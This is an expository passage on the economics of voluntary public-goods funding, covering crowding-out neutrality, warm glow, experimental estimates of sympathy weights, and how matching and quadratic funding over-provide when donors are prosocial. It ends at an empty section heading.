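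Suppose Gita and Hugo have incomes of 240 and 180, and each has a personal utility of ln x + ln F. A selfish donor with this utility wants F to equal their private spending. A donor who puts a sympathy weight of 0.5 on the other's utility also counts half of what the other gains from the good, and so wants F to be 1.5 times their private spending.

| | Gifts if selfish (Gita, Hugo) | F | Gifts with weights of 0.5 (Gita, Hugo) | F |
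|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100, 40 | 140 | 120, 60 | 180 |
| Transfer of 30 from Gita to Hugo | 70, 70 | 140 | 90, 90 | 180 |
| Tax of 20 each, spent on the good | 80, 20 | 140 | 100, 40 | 180 |
| Tax of 60 each, spent on the good | 30, 0 | 150 | 60, 0 | 180 |

Sympathy raises funding, but neutrality still holds because sympathetic donors also care only about what each person has left to spend and how much the good receives. The larger tax has an effect only if the two are selfish, because Hugo then gives only 40 before the tax and cannot cut that by 60. Even then, the tax of 120 raises funding by only 10.

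#### Some odd consequences

Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list several results of the 1986 paper that startled economists. One is that donors with the same preferences spend the same amount on themselves, whatever their incomes, so Gita earns 60 more than Hugo but is no better off.

Making incomes more equal can reduce funding. If Gita had 340 and Hugo had 80, and both were selfish, Gita would give 170 and Hugo would give nothing. Moving 100 from Gita to Hugo would cut total funding to 140.

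Everyone can gain when poorer people hand money to a richer donor, a result that Faias and colleagues attribute to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. Suppose one selfish person has 500 and 24 others have 100 each. The rich person gives 250 and the others give nothing. If each of the 24 hands the rich person 1, the rich person's gift rises to 262. Each of the 24 loses 1 per cent of their private spending and gets 4.8 per cent more of the good, so all 25 people are better off. But the 24 would need a collective agreement, since no one gains by handing over 1 alone.

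Neutrality can also extend across causes. Suppose one person gives to a museum, a second to both the museum and a hospital, and a third to the hospital. If the government moves money from the first person to the third, the first gives less to the museum and the third gives more to the hospital. The second then shifts money from the hospital to the museum, and both institutions receive as much as before.

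However, the exact result can fail if a transfer changes the prices of private goods. Barbieri and Malueg also show that with private information, donors may offset less or more than the full tax.

#### Money from outside the group

An outside grant makes the group as a whole richer, so donors with this kind of utility offset only part of it. If a foundation gives 35 to the public good, the sympathetic Gita and Hugo together give 20 less, and funding rises by 15. A larger group of donors offsets more of the grant. With 25 donors who have the same utility and a prosocial budget of 2, funding rises by about 11 per cent of the grant as long as all of them keep giving. In the usual 25-donor example, income has no effect on giving, so donors offset the entire grant until they are giving nothing.

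### Who still gives in a large group

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that in this model the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Donors with the same preferences spend the same amount on private consumption, so this amount is also the income threshold for giving. Only people with incomes above the threshold give, and they give the whole excess. When more people join, total gifts would rise at the current threshold, so existing donors give less and the threshold rises. As the population keeps growing, eventually only people near the top of the income range still give.

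The table below shows the share of people who give if incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone has the same utility function as Gita and Hugo.

| People | Selfish | Fixed budget, B = 2 | Fixed weight, α = 1/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | 13% | 22% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.24% | 33% |

Among a million selfish people, about 1 in 700 gives, and the good receives just under 100, the income of one rich person. A fixed budget of 2 triples the total but does not stop the decline. With a fixed weight on each person, the share settles at a third, because each newcomer gives the existing donors another reason to give. The result therefore depends on preferences staying the same as the group grows.

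Large charities such as the American Red Cross receive gifts from many people who are not rich. Andreoni concluded that the model in which altruism is the only motive for giving had little if any predictive power, and that a realistic model must include other motives. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) also found that assuming people care about their own gifts only for the effect on the total has untenable implications.

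### Warm glow and partial crowding out

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, developed a model, first published in 1989, in which people also enjoy the act of giving. Their utility is

U(x_i, F, c_i)

The donor now values their gift both because it adds to F, as the same amount from anyone else would, and because it gives them a warm glow that only their own gift can produce. Andreoni called this mixture of motives impure altruism.

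If a government taxes a donor 1 and gives it to the public good, the good receives as much as it would from a gift of 1, but the donor gets no warm glow. The donor therefore cuts their gift by less than 1, and total funding rises. With warm glow, transfers between donors also change total funding, which rises if the recipient is more altruistic than the person who loses the money.

A simple version of this utility is

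(1 − a − b) ln x + a ln F + b ln c

where a is the weight on the outcome and b the weight on warm glow. Suppose a donor has 46 and the government takes 6 of it for the good. The next table shows the donor's gift before and after the tax, first when others give 4 and then when they give 28.

| Donor | Others give 4 | Crowding out | Others give 28 | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 21 → 15 | 100% | 9 → 3 | 100% |
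| Both (a = 0.4, b = 0.1) | 21.5 → 16.4 | 84% | 14.9 → 11.5 | 57% |
| Warm glow only (a = 0, b = 0.5) | 23 → 20 | 50% | 23 → 20 | 50% |

For the donor with both motives, crowding out falls as others give more. Another unit achieves less when the good already has plenty of money, so warm glow, which donors get only from their own giving, becomes a larger part of the reason to give. The donor who cares only about warm glow still gives less after the tax, but only because it leaves them poorer.

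It is hard to infer donors' motives from a single measurement of crowding out. Someone who gives away 80 per cent of their income but has no interest in the outcome would cut their gift by 80 per cent of a tax that funds the public good, which could look like strong altruism with a little warm glow.

### Books for children after a fire

Most earlier experiments had measured crowding out at only one level of giving by others. Their estimates ranged from zero to 100 per cent, and in one study the estimate depended on how the experimenters described the tax. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, measured it at two levels.

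The experimenters recruited 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh and paired each with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation gave a fixed amount for books for the child, and the student could add to it. Nobody else gave the children books, so the student knew what the total would be. Each student made six decisions, with an endowment of $40 or $46 and a foundation gift of $4, $10, $28 or $34. The experimenters then picked one decision at random, carried it out and bought the books, which the American Red Cross delivered.

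Two pairs of decisions had the same structure as the tax in the table above. In each pair, the student's endowment fell from $46 to $40 while the foundation's gift rose by $6.

- When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10, students offset 97 per cent of the increase, which is statistically indistinguishable from all of it.
- When it rose from $28 to $34, they offset 82 per cent, which is significantly less than all of it.

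An experimenter who had tested only the lower level would have concluded that the students cared purely about the outcome. The drop between the two levels fits impure altruism, but the evidence for it is not very strong. When Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated both levels together, the drop was 18 percentage points (p = 0.07). Decisions in which the foundation gave more and the student's endowment stayed at $40 provide firmer support. In these, students offset 64 per cent of the increase at the lower level and 22 percentage points less at the higher one (p = 0.013).

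The students gave $20.82 on average. Fitting the logarithmic utility to all their decisions produced a weight of 0.594 on the outcome and only 0.021 on warm glow. When the researchers estimated the weights separately for each student, 37 cared only about the outcome, 33 had both motives and 8 cared only about warm glow. The other 7 gave everything or nothing too often for their weights to be estimated.

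Warm glow might matter more for other causes. The researchers warn that their estimates may be a poor guide to gifts to a donor's old university. The experiment also gave each student sole control over whether a child got better books, which favours concern for outcomes. Even so, the small weight on warm glow has large effects when others give a lot. A donor with an endowment of $40 has practically no motive except warm glow to add another dollar once others give more than about $62. For a charity so large that the donor's own money makes no visible difference, the fitted weights imply a gift of about $2 and almost no crowding out.

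### When the rich fund the good instead of helping the poor

Altruism raises total funding in Banerjee's model, as it did for Gita and Hugo, and it can turn non-donors into donors. If Gita's income is 290 and Hugo's is 130, a selfish Hugo gives nothing, but with altruism weights of 0.5 Hugo gives 10.

Because this model does not measure benefits in money, social welfare here means the sum of the two personal utilities. It is highest when Gita and Hugo each spend 105 privately and the good receives 210. Funding can exceed that level only if Hugo gives nothing. With weights of 0.5, the outcomes are:

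| Incomes (Gita, Hugo) | Gita's private spending | Hugo's private spending | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240, 180 | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| 320, 100 | 128 | 100 | 192 |
| 350, 70 | 140 | 70 | 210 |
| 400, 20 | 160 | 20 | 240 |
| 400, 20, if Gita can give Hugo money | 140 | 70 | 210 |

At incomes of 400 and 20, Gita would much rather give Hugo money directly. Another unit of money would add 1/20 to Hugo's utility and so 0.025 to Gita's prosocial utility, four times what Gita gets from spending a unit on the good or on herself. But Banerjee first assumes that social norms or transaction costs rule out gifts of money between people. Gita can then make Hugo better off only through the public good, so she puts 240 into it.

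If Gita can give Hugo money, she gives him 50 and cuts her contribution to 210. She stops there because Hugo's private spending is now half of hers, and with a weight of 0.5 she no longer gains by giving him more. In this example, she starts giving him money at exactly the level of inequality beyond which the good would otherwise be overfunded. With incomes of 320 and 100, Gita could give Hugo money but prefers not to, and the good remains underfunded. Transfers also leave Hugo's private spending well below the best level of 105.

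Gita's 240 is over-provision only if someone can also divide private spending equally, as the best level of 210 assumes. If Hugo's private spending is fixed at 20, the sum of personal utilities is highest at F = 267, so 240 is too little. Cutting funding to 210 and letting Gita keep the 30 would lower this sum. The problem at 240 is that the money would do more good if Hugo had it, which supports Banerjee's conclusion that public goods cannot replace income support for the poor.

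### What this means for a match

A fund can support a good with a fixed grant or by matching donations. Which works better depends on why donors give. Suppose the usual 25 donors each have a budget of 2 and together give 5. A second group of 25 donors also gives 5 in total, but these donors care only about warm glow, and each gets a satisfaction of 0.2 ln c from giving c.

| Donors | No outside money | Grant of 5 | One-for-one match |
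|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Gifts 5, F = 5 | Gifts 0, F = 5 | Gifts 5.5, F = 11 |
| Warm glow only | Gifts 5, F = 5 | Gifts 5, F = 10 | Gifts 5, F = 10 |

Donors who care about the outcome withdraw their own money when the fund gives a grant, so the grant adds nothing to the total. A match makes each of their gifts add more to the total, and they give slightly more. For warm-glow donors, a grant works as well as a match, because neither changes the pleasure of giving. A fund that knew only that both groups gave 5 could not predict how either group would respond.

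A match affects donors who care about outcomes only if it brings in money that the good would not otherwise have received. Andreoni lists neutral subsidies among the implausible predictions of the model without warm glow. A subsidy can be neutral if the match comes from tax money that would go to the same good anyway. When a donor gives 1, the match adds 1 but leaves 1 less in tax money for the good. Total funding rises by only 1, so a donor who cares about outcomes gives as if there were no match.

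Quadratic funding bases its match on the size of each person's gift, which it uses as evidence of how much the donor values the good. Warm glow makes that evidence unreliable, since people who enjoy giving may give to a good that they hardly value. Unequal incomes also make it unreliable. With weights of 0.5, Gita gave 120 and Hugo gave 60, although their preferences were identical. Sympathy distorts the evidence too, because a sympathetic donor's gift partly reflects benefits to people who may also be giving on their own behalf.

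## How much weight people give to others in experiments

A prosocial budget of 0.5 brings the 25 donors to F = 2, and a budget of 8 brings them to F = 17. To find out which budget is more realistic, economists have to measure sympathy weights, usually by varying the price of helping. Someone who would give up at most 10 cents to get another person $1 has a sympathy weight of 0.1 on that person.

### Separating the cost of a gift from its benefit

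In the linear game, a higher return on the pot both lowers the cost of a gift to the giver and raises its value to everyone else. People give more when the return is higher, but this might be because they care about others or because they make more mistakes when mistakes cost less. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the giver's cost and the others' benefit separately.

Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, did this with groups of four at the California Institute of Technology. Before each decision, every player learned what a token was worth to them if they kept it, a number drawn at random from 1 to 20. A contributed token instead paid V to each of the four players, including the giver, with V set at 3, 6, 10 or 15. The two motives then predict different cutoffs:

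- A selfish player contributes when the token is worth less than V.
- A player with a weight of α on each of the others contributes when it is worth less than (1 + 3α)V.
- A player who gets a warm glow of g from each contributed token does so when it is worth less than V + g.

The best-fitting single cutoff was 1.1 times V, which misclassified 12.5 per cent of the choices. If sympathy explains all of the extra 0.1, the weight on each other player is only about 0.03. In the published version, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) found a warm glow that was statistically significant but small on average, and rejected sympathy as an explanation.

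That rejection is weaker than it sounds, because the two motives predict nearly the same choices in this design. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, compared the average warm glow of about 2.2 points with a sympathy weight of 0.067. At V = 10, the cutoff is 12.2 with warm glow and 12 with sympathy. The predictions differ most clearly for a token worth 4 when V is 3, where the choice changed the player's earnings by 1.65 cents.

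#### Allowing for mistakes

Some of Palfrey and Prisbrey's players made choices that neither motive explains. They kept the token in 4 per cent of the decisions where contributing it would have earned them more money. In the usual linear game, a selfish player earns the most by giving nothing, and nobody can give less than that, so a selfish player's mistakes always take the form of giving too much. A researcher who attributes every gift to sympathy will therefore overestimate how much sympathy players have.

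Anderson and colleagues handle this with a noisy-choice model. The probability that a player gives x is proportional to

exp(U(x)/μ)

where U(x) is the player's expected utility from giving x, including sympathy, and μ is the amount of noise. When μ is close to zero, players almost always make the best choice. When μ is very large, they choose almost at random. In between, they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The model also requires players' expectations about one another to match how people actually choose, noise included, which makes it a noisy version of a Nash equilibrium. In the linear game this requirement has no effect on giving, because other people's gifts add the same amount to U(x) whatever x is.

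The model explains why average gifts tend towards the middle. Whether the best choice is to give nothing or everything, noise moves the average towards half the endowment, but never past it.

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, used this model to estimate sympathy from the choices of 32 undergraduates in South Carolina and Virginia. Each had 25 tokens worth 5 cents apiece. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of a group of two or four. The students made ten decisions without learning what anyone else had done, and a die roll then determined which decision counted. Because the decisions were one-off, the students had no reason to give in the hope that others would reciprocate later.

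The best estimates were a sympathy weight of 0.10 and noise of 19 cents. Suppose a token costs the giver 3 cents and brings 2 cents to each of three others. A student with a weight of 0.10 values the others' 6 cents at 0.6 cents, so each extra token lowers the student's utility by 2.4 cents. Giving one more token is therefore exp(−2.4/19), or 0.88, times as likely, and the model's average gift is 6.4 tokens. The next table compares the model's predictions with the actual gifts and with what equally noisy selfish players would give.

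| Group size | Cost to giver per token | Gain to each other person | Actual gift | Model with α = 0.10 | Model with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 cents | 2 cents | 4.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 3 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3 cents | 6 cents | 10.5 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 1 cent | 2 cents | 10.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 1 cent | 4 cents | 10.6 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 1 cent | 6 cents | 14.3 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
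| 2 | 1 cent | 12 cents | 14.5 | 13.1 | 9.6 |

Noise accounts for most of the giving. When contributing a token costs 1 cent, selfish but noisy players would contribute almost 10 of their 25 tokens. But noise cannot explain why students in groups of four gave twice as much when others gained 6 cents per token instead of 2, at the same cost to the giver. Warm glow cannot explain it either, and its effect was insignificant when Goeree and colleagues added it to the model.

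Students differed a lot. Three never gave anything, and the estimated weights for the rest ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45. These individual figures are rough because each comes from only ten choices. The overall estimate also comes from few students, each with tokens worth only $1.25 in total. Its standard error of 0.01 assumes that one person's ten choices are independent, and allowing weights to differ between people doubles the standard error.

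Anderson and colleagues had earlier estimated a weight of 0.067 from other researchers' experiments with groups of 4, 10 and 40. This estimate depends heavily on the games with a low return, where larger groups gave more. In the games where each contributed unit returned 0.75 to every player, group size made no difference to giving and they found no sympathy.

### Choosing between two divisions of money

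In a public goods game, players may also be thinking about what others will do. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to divide money with someone who has no decision to make. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) used such choices to test whether people give consistently as the price of giving changes. According to Goeree and colleagues, selfish preferences described about half of the participants, about a third equalised payoffs, and another fifth gave most of the tokens to whoever could get the most money for them.

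Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, gave 174 students in Zurich a much larger set of choices. Each choice was between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. The researchers varied the price of helping and whether the student was better or worse off than the partner. Before some choices, the partner had done something kind or unkind. Each student made 117 choices and repeated them three months later. The researchers dropped 14 students whose choices were too inconsistent to analyse.

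In their model, a student puts a weight of β on the partner's payoff and 1 − β on their own, which amounts to a sympathy weight of β/(1 − β). The typical student had a β of about 0.25 when ahead of the partner and 0.095 when behind, which translate into sympathy weights of 0.33 and 0.105. Three types of student fitted the choices better than one average student:

| Type | Share of students | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
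|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 35–40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Dislikes being behind | About 10% | About 0 | Negative |

The weights also depend on how the partner has behaved. After the partner acts kindly, the weight a strongly altruistic student gives them rises from 0.86 to 1.59 when the student is ahead, and from 0.19 to 0.45 when the student is behind.

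Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, whereas Andreoni and Miller classified half of their participants as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues gave participants many chances to help at very low cost, which can distinguish a weight of 0.1 from zero. Their three types stayed much the same over three months and predicted students' behavior in other games almost as well as separate estimates for each student did.

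The main doubt is whether Zurich students resemble other people. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in Germany in which about two-thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind. They found no such type among their students. Another limitation is that each choice involved only one other person.

The gap between 0.33 and 0.105 matters for public goods because a donor who gives more than everyone else ends up behind them. An experimenter who measured sympathy only among people who were ahead would overestimate the sympathy of such a donor.

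#### Kantian motives

People who give because they ask what would happen if everyone gave, a Kantian motive, may behave just like people who give out of sympathy. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) therefore estimates both motives together, using a laboratory experiment on social dilemmas. Two or three types described the participants well. Every type combined some Kantian concern with a dislike of earning more than others, earning less, or both.

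If this is right, estimates of sympathy from public goods games are probably too high when they leave out Kantian reasoning. The error may be harmless when predicting direct giving among identical donors, but it matters more when donors expect others to hold back.

### Confusion or concern for others

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue that gifts in these games don't reveal sympathy. In *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013), they compared the usual game with one in which participants put money into a "black box" without knowing that it benefited anyone else. People gave similar amounts in both. When the researchers made the benefit to others more obvious, people gave less.

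In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), they and Claire El Mouden had people play against computers, which gain nothing from a gift. Many participants in ordinary public goods games are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and the same pattern appeared with computers. People who misunderstood how to earn the most money also gave more. On the view that confusion explains this giving, it declines over repeated rounds because players gradually learn that it costs them money.

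The noisy-choice model removes only part of this problem. It treats mistakes as random, but a confused player might make the same mistake every time. For example, someone who mistook the benefit to others for a benefit to themselves would give more as that benefit rose, and the model would count this as sympathy.

Several findings suggest that confusion is not the whole explanation. Anderson and colleagues point out that giving jumps back up when experimenters announce a new series of rounds, which is hard to explain if giving fell only because players had learned to keep their money. They also describe an experiment in which Andreoni paid players according to how their earnings ranked within the group, so that helping others lowered the giver's own rank and pay. Giving fell sharply but not to zero, and Andreoni attributed what was left to confusion. Anderson and colleagues caution that paying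 by rank changes the game, so the remaining giving may not measure confusion in the usual version.

A choice between two divisions of money is harder to misunderstand than a public goods game. Bruhin and colleagues also checked each student's answers to questions about the instructions. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that such questions do not guarantee understanding. However, their black box and computer experiments used public goods games, so they are weaker evidence against the Zurich estimates than against those of Goeree and colleagues.

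#### People who match others only when it helps

Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, tested whether conditional cooperators understand what they are doing. They recruited 148 people at the University of East Anglia and put them in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Every participant stated how much they would give for each possible average gift by the other three. In the ordinary linear game, where a token was worth £1 to its owner or 40p to every member of the group, the participants included:

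- 32 per cent who gave nothing or nearly nothing
- 22 per cent who gave about half as much as the others
- 27 per cent who matched the others almost exactly, whom Fallucchi and colleagues call strong conditional cooperators

The same people also played three games in which each additional token a player kept was worth less to them, so even a selfish player should give some away. In one of these games, the most profitable gift is 7 tokens, and giving fewer leaves both the giver and the rest of the group worse off. If the others gave 3 on average, someone who matched them out of habit or confusion would also give 3.

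The typical strong conditional cooperator gave 7 in that case and matched the others only when they gave more than 7. In another game, the most profitable gift fell from 9 tokens to 4 as others gave more. The typical strong conditional cooperator's gift fell with it at first, then rose because matching had begun to benefit the group. Simply copying others would not produce this pattern. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that most of these people understood the game and were following a social norm of cooperation.

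The evidence is less clear for the people who gave half as much, because their choices in two of the other three games were hard to distinguish from those of selfish players. Fallucchi and colleagues also did not include computer players, so they cannot say whether someone who understands the payoffs would still match a computer out of habit. Their results do make confusion an unlikely explanation for most of the strong conditional cooperators, who are about a quarter of the sample.

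Even if conditional cooperators are not confused, a fixed sympathy weight describes them poorly, because they give more when others give more. In the linear game, a gift brings others the same benefit however much they have given, so a donor with a fixed weight has no reason to match them. If the public good has diminishing returns, such a donor gives less when others give more. A weight estimated from conditional cooperators' gifts therefore partly reflects how much they expect others to give.

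#### When the same payoffs lead to different gifts

The starting point of a game also affects giving. Players can begin with money and put some into a shared pot, or the money can begin in the pot and players can take some out. Cox, Sadiraj and Tang (2020), in *Morally Monotonic Choice in Public Good Games*, review many experiments where both versions offered the same final payoffs. The pot generally ended up larger when people put money in than when they took it out. A donor who cares only about final payoffs should leave the same amount in the pot either way, so a researcher would infer a different sympathy weight from each version. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by moral reference points, which depend partly on what each player starts with.

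A sympathy weight can also fail to predict how people choose between public goods. In the five experiments reported in *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems*, 900 people decided how much to give to two goods, one of which benefited some members of the group more than others. When the unequal good was also more efficient, the people who gained most from it favoured it. Those who gained least largely ignored efficiency and preferred the good with equal benefits. A donor who put the same positive weight on everyone else would place some value on the extra benefit to others.

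### From one other person to 24

If a donor puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 24 others, then B = 24 × 0.1 = 2.4, and direct giving reaches F = 5.8. But most of these experiments used very small groups, and people may put less weight on each person when there are 24 others instead of one or three.

Goeree and colleagues' results point to some shrinkage. In three comparisons, a token brought others the same total at the same cost to the giver, but the money went either to one person or in equal parts to three. A fixed weight predicts equal gifts. Instead, the students gave more to one person each time:

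| Cost to giver | Total gain to others | Gift when one person gains | Gift when three people share the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| 1 cent | 12 cents | 14.5 | 10.6 |

They then ran a further experiment with 12 students in which groups had up to 12 members. A fixed weight overestimated how much more people would give in the larger groups. The predictions were better with the utility function

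0.87 ln(own earnings) + 0.13 ln(everyone else's total earnings)

When everyone earns the same, this puts a weight of 0.13/0.87, or 0.15, on all the other people combined. That is a fixed prosocial budget of 0.15, which would bring the 25 donors only to F = 1.3. But a fixed budget is too pessimistic for some of the other data. It predicts no change in giving when the group grows and the gain per person stays constant, yet when Goeree and colleagues enlarged the group from two to four in this way, gifts rose in three of four comparisons.

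The data that Anderson and colleagues used favour a fixed weight, at least when the return is low. When each unit contributed returned 0.3 to every player, people gave 6 per cent of their money in groups of 4, 23 per cent in groups of 10 and 58 per cent in groups of 40. With a fixed weight of 0.067, the budget rises from 0.2 in the smallest groups to 2.6 in the largest, just above the 2.33 at which giving everything becomes worthwhile. But most public goods experiments of this kind keep the same people together for many rounds, so players may give to encourage others. They have more reason to do so in a large group, because if everyone gives everything, each player's money is multiplied by 1.2 in a group of 4 and by 12 in a group of 40.

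Andreoni's study of gifts to groups, described earlier, falls between these two results. At the rate it measured, 24 people would receive about 8.7 times as much total concern as one. The choice between these assumptions changes the prediction for the 25 donors more than the choice between experiments:

| Weight on one other person | What happens with 24 others | B | Funding level | Share of best welfare |
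|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Fixed budget | 0.10 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 0.10 | Andreoni's rate | 0.87 | 2.7 | 43% |
| 0.10 | Fixed weight | 2.4 | 5.8 | 61% |
| 0.33 | Fixed budget | 0.33 | 1.7 | 32% |
| 0.33 | Andreoni's rate | 2.9 | 6.8 | 65% |
| 0.33 | Fixed weight | 8.0 | 17 | 87% |

All six funding levels are far below the best level of 49. The last row is the least likely, given the evidence on group size, and it uses a weight that the Zurich students gave others only when they were ahead. If each of the 25 donors applied the two Zurich weights to every other person and all gave the same amount, any funding level from 6 to 17 could be an equilibrium. This is because a donor who gave more would fall behind and care less about the others, while one who gave less would move ahead and care more.

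The average weight can also be misleading, because under direct giving the most sympathetic donor pays for everything when donors otherwise value the good equally. Goeree and colleagues estimated a mean weight of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.14. In random groups of 25 people with such weights, the highest weight would average about 0.38. If that donor cared equally about each of the others, funding would reach about 19, more than three times the level when everyone has a weight of 0.10.

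This donor would pay 19 for a personal benefit of 6, a far larger sacrifice than any of the 32 students could make with $1.25 in tokens. Goeree and colleagues doubt that someone who gives up 10 cents so that another person gets $1 would also give up $100 so that a stranger gets $1,000.

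## Matching funds and quadratic funding with prosocial donors

Experimental estimates of the prosocial budget of 25 donors range from about 0.1 to 8. Across that range, direct giving leaves the good far below its best funding level of 49. A matching fund can make up the difference by adding outside money to each gift. But if it adds as much as selfish donors would need to reach 49, sympathetic donors push funding past that level.

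### Matching at a fixed rate

Suppose a fund adds m to every unit that donors give, so that a gift of 1 raises funding by 1 + m. A selfish donor stops giving where (1 + m)u′(F) = 1. For n identical people, the best level of funding is where n × u′(F) = 1, so selfish donors reach it if 1 + m = n. With 25 selfish donors, the fund should add 24 for every 1 they give.

A sympathetic donor values the next unit of funding at (1 + B)u′(F), and the same comparison gives

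1 + m = n/(1 + B)

| Prosocial budget B | Right match for each 1 given | Donors give | Fund adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1.96 | 47.04 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 3.92 | 45.08 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 5.88 | 43.12 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 7.84 | 41.16 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 17.64 | 31.36 |
| 24 | 0 | 49 | 0 |

If the fund keeps adding 24 for 1 when donors have a budget of 2, funding reaches 149. Buterin and colleagues note that real matching schemes mostly set their rates arbitrarily, and mention New York City's 6-for-1 match on small campaign donations. At that rate, the 25 donors would bring funding to 13 if they were selfish, to 41 with a budget of 2, and to 49 with a budget of about 2.6.

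A fixed matching rate also cannot suit every good. If only five people use a good, and each has the usual benefit of 2 ln(F + 1), the best funding level is 9 and the right match for selfish donors is 4 for 1. A match of 24 for 1 would raise funding to 49. If the users value the good unequally, only the person who values it most gives, as under direct giving, and the right rate depends on that person's share of the total benefit. The fund would have to know how many people use the good and how much each values it before choosing a rate.

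### Quadratic funding and selfish donors

Quadratic funding (QF) works out the match from the gifts themselves. A good that receives gifts c_1 to c_n ends up with

F = (√c_1 + √c_2 + … + √c_n)²

The matching fund pays the difference between total funding F and the sum of the gifts. Four gifts of 1 produce 16 in funding, so the fund pays 12. A single gift of 4 produces 4, so the fund pays nothing.

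To see what selfish donors do, write S for the sum of the square roots, so that F = S². One more small unit from donor i raises √c_i by 1/(2√c_i), and this raises F by 2S times as much, or S/√c_i. A donor who accounts for a tenth of S therefore adds 10 to funding for each extra unit given. Donor i stops where u_i′(F) × S/√c_i = 1, which is the same as

u_i′(F) = √c_i/S

The right side is donor i's share of S. The donors' shares add up to 1, so their marginal benefits do too. This is Samuelson's condition, so F is at its best level.

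In equilibrium, each donor's share of the cost of the next unit equals their own marginal benefit from it. Each of the 25 donors accounts for 1/25 of S and so faces a 24-for-1 match. Each gives 0.0784, and total funding is 49. For the good with five users, the same formula gives each user a 4-for-1 match, and nobody has to count the users in advance.

Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, prove that an equilibrium exists under standard conditions. They also compare QF with rules that raise each gift to a power other than 1/2. If everyone gives, a power above 1/2 leads selfish donors to underfund the good, and a power below 1/2 leads them to overfund it.

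But this comparison, like the proof that QF is efficient, assumes that donors know one another's preferences. When they don't, Freitas and Maldonado find that QF is efficient only in special cases, such as when everyone's benefit is proportional to √F, in which case a selfish donor's best gift doesn't depend on what the others give.

Real donors would also find the calculation hard. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* gives an example in which 1,000 people each give $1, and if one of them gives $2 instead, funding rises by more than $800. The post predicts that people will mostly give whatever they like and hope for a good match. QF is not efficient with such donors, or with donors who give for the warm glow. If each of the 25 donors gives 0.2 because they enjoy giving, QF turns their total of 5 into funding of 125, regardless of how much they value the good.

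### Why sympathetic donors overshoot

A prosocial donor applies the same stopping rule to prosocial utility:

û_i′(F) = √c_i/S

The shares still add up to 1, so the donors' prosocial marginal utilities now do too. Each includes the donor's own marginal benefit plus, through sympathy, some of other people's, so the personal marginal benefits alone add up to less than 1. Since marginal benefits fall as funding rises, F must be above its best level.

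The main theorem of Miller and colleagues is that quadratic funding (QF) over-provides a good if even one donor has any sympathy for another person who would still gain from more funding. Ben's benefit raises both his own gift and the gifts of everyone who cares about him, so the formula counts it more than once.

The theorem gives only the direction of the error, but for identical donors the same equation also gives its size. Each donor's prosocial marginal utility is (1 + B)u′(F), so (1 + B) × n × u′(F) = 1. In the 25-donor example, this makes F = 49 + 50B.

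| B | Funding under QF | Donors give | Fund adds | Welfare | Share of best welfare | Share under direct giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 1.96 | 47.04 | 146.6 | 100% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 74 | 2.96 | 71.04 | 141.9 | 97% | 36% |
| 1 | 99 | 3.96 | 95.04 | 131.3 | 90% | 45% |
| 2 | 149 | 5.96 | 143.04 | 101.5 | 69% | 58% |
| 3 | 199 | 7.96 | 191.04 | 65.9 | 45% | 66% |

The welfare figures count both the donors' and the fund's shares of the cost. Welfare is negative when the budget exceeds about 4.7, so the group and the fund together would be better off without the good.

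At B = 2, each donor pays 0.24 and gets a personal benefit of 10. But the 100 units above the best level bring the group only 54.9 in benefits, and the fund pays for 96 of them. The fixed 24-for-1 match produces exactly the same excess, so the excess comes from designing a match for selfish donors, not from the square roots in quadratic funding.

When sympathy is unequal, QF favours goods whose users are well liked. It weights each person's marginal benefit by the sum of everyone's sympathy weights for that person, which is 1.5 for Ann, 1.3 for Ben and 1.1 for Cara. With their benefits of 10, 20 and 40 times ln(F + 1), the best funding level for the park is 69. QF provides 84, because 1.5 × 10 + 1.3 × 20 + 1.1 × 40 = 85. The welfare loss is only 0.6 per cent, since Cara gets most of the benefit and the others care little about her.

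### When no match is better than quadratic funding

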